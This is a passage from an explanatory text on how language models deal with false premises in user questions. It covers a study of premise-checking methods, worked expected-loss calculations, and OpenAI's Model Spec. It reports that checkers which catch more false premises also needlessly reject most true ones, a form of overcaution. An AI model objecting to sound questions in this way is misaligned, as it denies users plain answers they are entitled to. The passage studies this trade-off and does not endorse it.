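The model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. Their edits were also very narrow. Finetuning on thousands of varied documents has led larger models to use a false claim in plans and estimates, so the failure may have more to do with brief edits than with models in general. Models may still have trouble revising beliefs coherently when new evidence arrives, because pretraining uses a fixed collection of text and nothing in it requires them to do so. Hase and colleagues cite the finding that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, as a hint that they may pick up part of this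 skill anyway.

Confidence is also hard to edit, because a model can express it in two ways. It can give "450°F" a probability of 0.8 as the next word, or it can give a probability of about 1 to the words "450°F, I'm 80% sure". Training that corrects one may leave the other unchanged, and users normally see only the text, not the probabilities.

### The cost of checking every premise

Many researchers have tried to make models catch more false presuppositions in users' questions. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Shenran Wang, Vered Shwartz and Hila Gonen tested how this affects the way models handle questions whose premises are true. They used four collections that mix questions with true and false premises: real search queries, real questions from Reddit, artificial questions about famous people and other entities, and Cancer-Myth, a set of questions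 about cancer that a language model wrote and experts checked.

The researchers compared plain answering with several remedies on Gemini 3 Flash and four open models with around 8 billion parameters. Some remedies told the model to look for mistakes before answering. Others had it list the question's presuppositions and check each one before answering. They also finetuned a model, switched off parts of another that earlier work had linked to the problem, and used an automatic method to improve the prompt.

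Gemini 3 Flash then scored every answer from 1 to 5. For a question with a false premise, an answer scored 1 if it ignored or reinforced the mistake, and 5 if it identified and explained it. For an ordinary question, an answer scored 1 if it wrongly objected to the premise, and 5 if it raised no objection.

In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. The researchers therefore wanted to know how common false premises are in practice. They labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found a false premise in about 13%. Earlier estimates for natural questions were 21% and 25%, and some test collections contain nothing else. The overall score for a method is

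V = P × V(false) + (1 − P) × V(true),

where P is the share of questions with a false premise, and V(false) and V(true) are the method's average marks on the two kinds of question. With P at 0.13, the researchers found that plain answering did best overall. The worst method was to ask the model whether the question contained a false assumption and answer accordingly.

Gemini 3 Flash's marks on Cancer-Myth, without reference passages, show how the best choice depends on P. The first two columns of figures are averages of those marks, and the formula gives the rest.

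| Method | False premise | True premise | Overall at P = 5% | At 13% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 2.19 | 5.00 | **4.86** | 4.63 | 3.31 | 2.75 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.80 | **4.65** | 3.76 | 3.39 |
| List the presuppositions, assess them, then answer | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.68 | 3.75 | **4.17** | 4.34 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.68 | 2.86 | 3.96 | **4.43** |

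Someone who tested these methods only on false premises would choose the last one, which is the worst of the four when a realistic share of questions have false premises. Plain answering and the prompt tuned on both kinds of question are almost equal at 13%. In this setting, a developer could catch more false premises with almost no loss in overall performance.

An answer to an ordinary question gets a 5 if it doesn't question the premise, and the judge was instructed to ignore helpfulness. Gemini's perfect 5.00 therefore shows that it never raised a needless objection, but doesn't measure how good its medical answers were.

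The 13% is also a rough estimate from 100 questions, and the annotators agreed on 85% of them. They discarded questions they lacked the expertise to label, and false premises may be more common among those. The paper warns that people without specialist knowledge may make more mistakes when they ask about medicine or law.

### Why the checks fail

To find the cause of the trade-off, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen gave the models correct lists of presuppositions, so the models only had to judge whether each one was true. They rejected nearly all the false ones, but also most of the true ones. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini without reference passages rejected 93% of false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of true ones. Qwen2.5 7B, given all the available passages, rejected every false presupposition but accepted only 7% of the true ones, which is only slightly better than answering "false" every time.

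Extra evidence had mixed effects. A few relevant passages often helped the open models recognise true presuppositions in the artificial questions, but many passages usually did not. On the same questions, Gemini did best with web search, accepting 76% of true presuppositions. Letting it reason first lowered its acceptance rate by about 15 points when it was given passages, and slightly or not at all when it searched the web or had no passages. On Cancer-Myth, reasoning made it reject more true presuppositions in every case. The researchers' explanation is that the models tend to reject whatever they can't verify.

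Some presuppositions labeled true in Cancer-Myth are debatable. In one question, a pregnant woman's oncologist has advised her to end the pregnancy to improve her chances against breast cancer, and the family asks about surrogacy. The annotator recorded the presupposition that ending a pregnancy is recommended in the treatment of breast cancer. A careful checker could reasonably deny that this is a general rule.

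Bayes' rule shows how little a rejection from such a checker means. Suppose that each question has one presupposition worth checking and that 13% of these are false. Gemini's rates on Cancer-Myth give

P(false, if rejected) = (0.13 × 0.93) / (0.13 × 0.93 + 0.87 × 0.67) = 0.17.

The rejection raises the probability that the premise is false from 13% to only 17%. Even with the better rates Gemini achieved on the artificial questions using web search, the probability would rise only to 37%. A checker that catches 93% of false premises would have to reject fewer than about 14% of true ones for a rejected premise to be more likely false than true.

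The same checker is more useful when it accepts a premise. The probability that the premise is false then falls from 13% to 3%.

A better-informed model could do better both on questions with false premises and on questions with true ones. Without special instructions, Gemini received full marks on 70% of the Reddit questions with false premises, compared with 20% for Qwen2.5 7B, and it almost never objected to a true premise there. The trade-off depends on how much the model knows, and models that know more can object more often with less risk of rejecting true premises.

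### Choosing a reply

The overall score gives equal weight to a missed mistake and a needless correction, but how much harm each does depends on the question. Suppose a user writes "Since cakes are baked at 450°F, how long should mine stay in the oven?" The table lists four ways to respond, with invented penalties for a case in which a missed mistake does considerable harm.

| Policy | Example reply | Cost if the premise is true | Cost if it is false |
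|---|---|---|---|
| Go along | "About 15 minutes." | 0 | 20 |
| Answer and flag | "About 15 minutes, but that is hotter than usual, so check the recipe." | 1 | 4 |
| Ask | "Does your recipe give 450°F, or is that a general rule you've heard?" | 2 | 2 |
| Correct first | "Most cakes bake at about 350°F. At that temperature, allow 30 minutes." | 10 | 0 |

If q is the probability that the premise is false, the expected loss of each policy is (1 − q) times its loss when the premise is true plus q times its loss when the premise is false. With these numbers, a model should go along with the premise when q is below about 6%, flag it between 6% and 33%, ask about it between 33% and 80%, and correct it above 80%. If a missed mistake did a tenth as much harm, whether or not the premise was flagged, going along would have the lowest expected loss up to about 38%.

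A weak checker could still be useful under such a scheme. When the Cancer-Myth checker accepts a premise, the chance that the premise is false is 3%, low enough for the model to go along with it. When the checker rejects a premise, that chance is 17%, which is enough to justify a flag but far too low for a correction. Many of the methods that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested turned every rejection into a correction. However, this checker would reject about 70% of premises, and users who saw a warning on most answers would soon stop reading the warnings. That would increase the drawbacks of flagging and reduce its benefit.

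**Going along** with a premise is appropriate when the premise doesn't affect what the user will do, such as what Stalnaker's philosopher is drinking at the party. It is also appropriate when the user wants to explore a supposition, as a novelist or someone preparing for a debate might.

Answering a question while flagging its doubtful premise works when the answer is useful even if the premise is wrong. It works badly when the whole answer depends on the premise, because a hurried reader may use the answer and skip the warning.

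**Correcting first** fits the cake question as it stands, at least for a model that knows the usual temperature well. The mistake affects what the user is about to do, and a baking time for 450°F won't help someone who should be using 350°F. The correction can be short, and a good one also gives the baking time for 350°F.

**Asking** the user helps only if they know something the model doesn't, such as whether a baking temperature comes from a particular recipe or whether their oven runs cool. Asking "Are you sure that cakes are baked at 450°F?" would achieve little, since the user has already shown what they think. If the uncertainty is about the world, a model that can search should look the answer up.

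### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules that bear on this choice. By default, a model should not mislead users by stating falsehoods or deliberately leaving out facts that would significantly change what they believe. It should also be open about what it knows and how confident it is, and be willing to disagree with the user.

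Applying the rule about withholding information to presuppositions gives much the same result as weighing the drawbacks above. A model that knows the usual temperature but gives a baking time for 450°F without comment withholds information that would change the user's understanding. Leaving a mistaken remark about somebody's drink uncorrected probably doesn't withhold anything that important.

OpenAI also wants models to give the same factual answer however a user phrases a question, including when the question presupposes a claim. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) bases this on the principle that users can change a model's tone through hints, but only explicit instructions should change its commitment to truthfulness and objectivity.

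On this principle, a model should reply differently to "Suppose cakes are baked at 450°F" and "Since cakes are baked at 450°F", although both use the same claim as a premise. "Suppose" makes the premise an explicit instruction, which the model can follow. "Since" only presupposes the claim, and that shouldn't affect what the model treats as true.

The *Model Spec* also gives examples in which a model should write something one-sided or untrue, such as an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, or invented government statistics for a satirical article. For the statistics, OpenAI reasons that making things up isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. A request to "compile a report confirming that cakes are baked at 450°F" is harder to classify because it could come from someone who knowingly wants one side of a case, or from someone who believes the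 claim and will rely on the report.

In one OpenAI example, a false premise could do serious harm, and how the model corrects it matters as much as whether it does. A distressed user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, and asks for help working out why the newscasters "may be targeting" them. OpenAI rejects a reply that accepts the premise and suggests hidden microphones and satellites. It recommends one that acknowledges the stress, explains that the model can't say why newscasters would single the user out, adds that stress can produce such experiences, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. This reply avoids both accepting the premise and bluntly telling the user that they are wrong.

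These rules describe a target, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document. It lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among the behaviours that may need their own training methods. The document also keeps changing. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users aged 13 to 17.

A developer could test the rule about phrasing by presenting one fact to a model in three ways: as a direct question, as a presupposition and as an explicit supposition. The model should give the same facts in the first two cases and work from the user's version only in the third. GPT-4o fell well short of this in the tests on German party positions.
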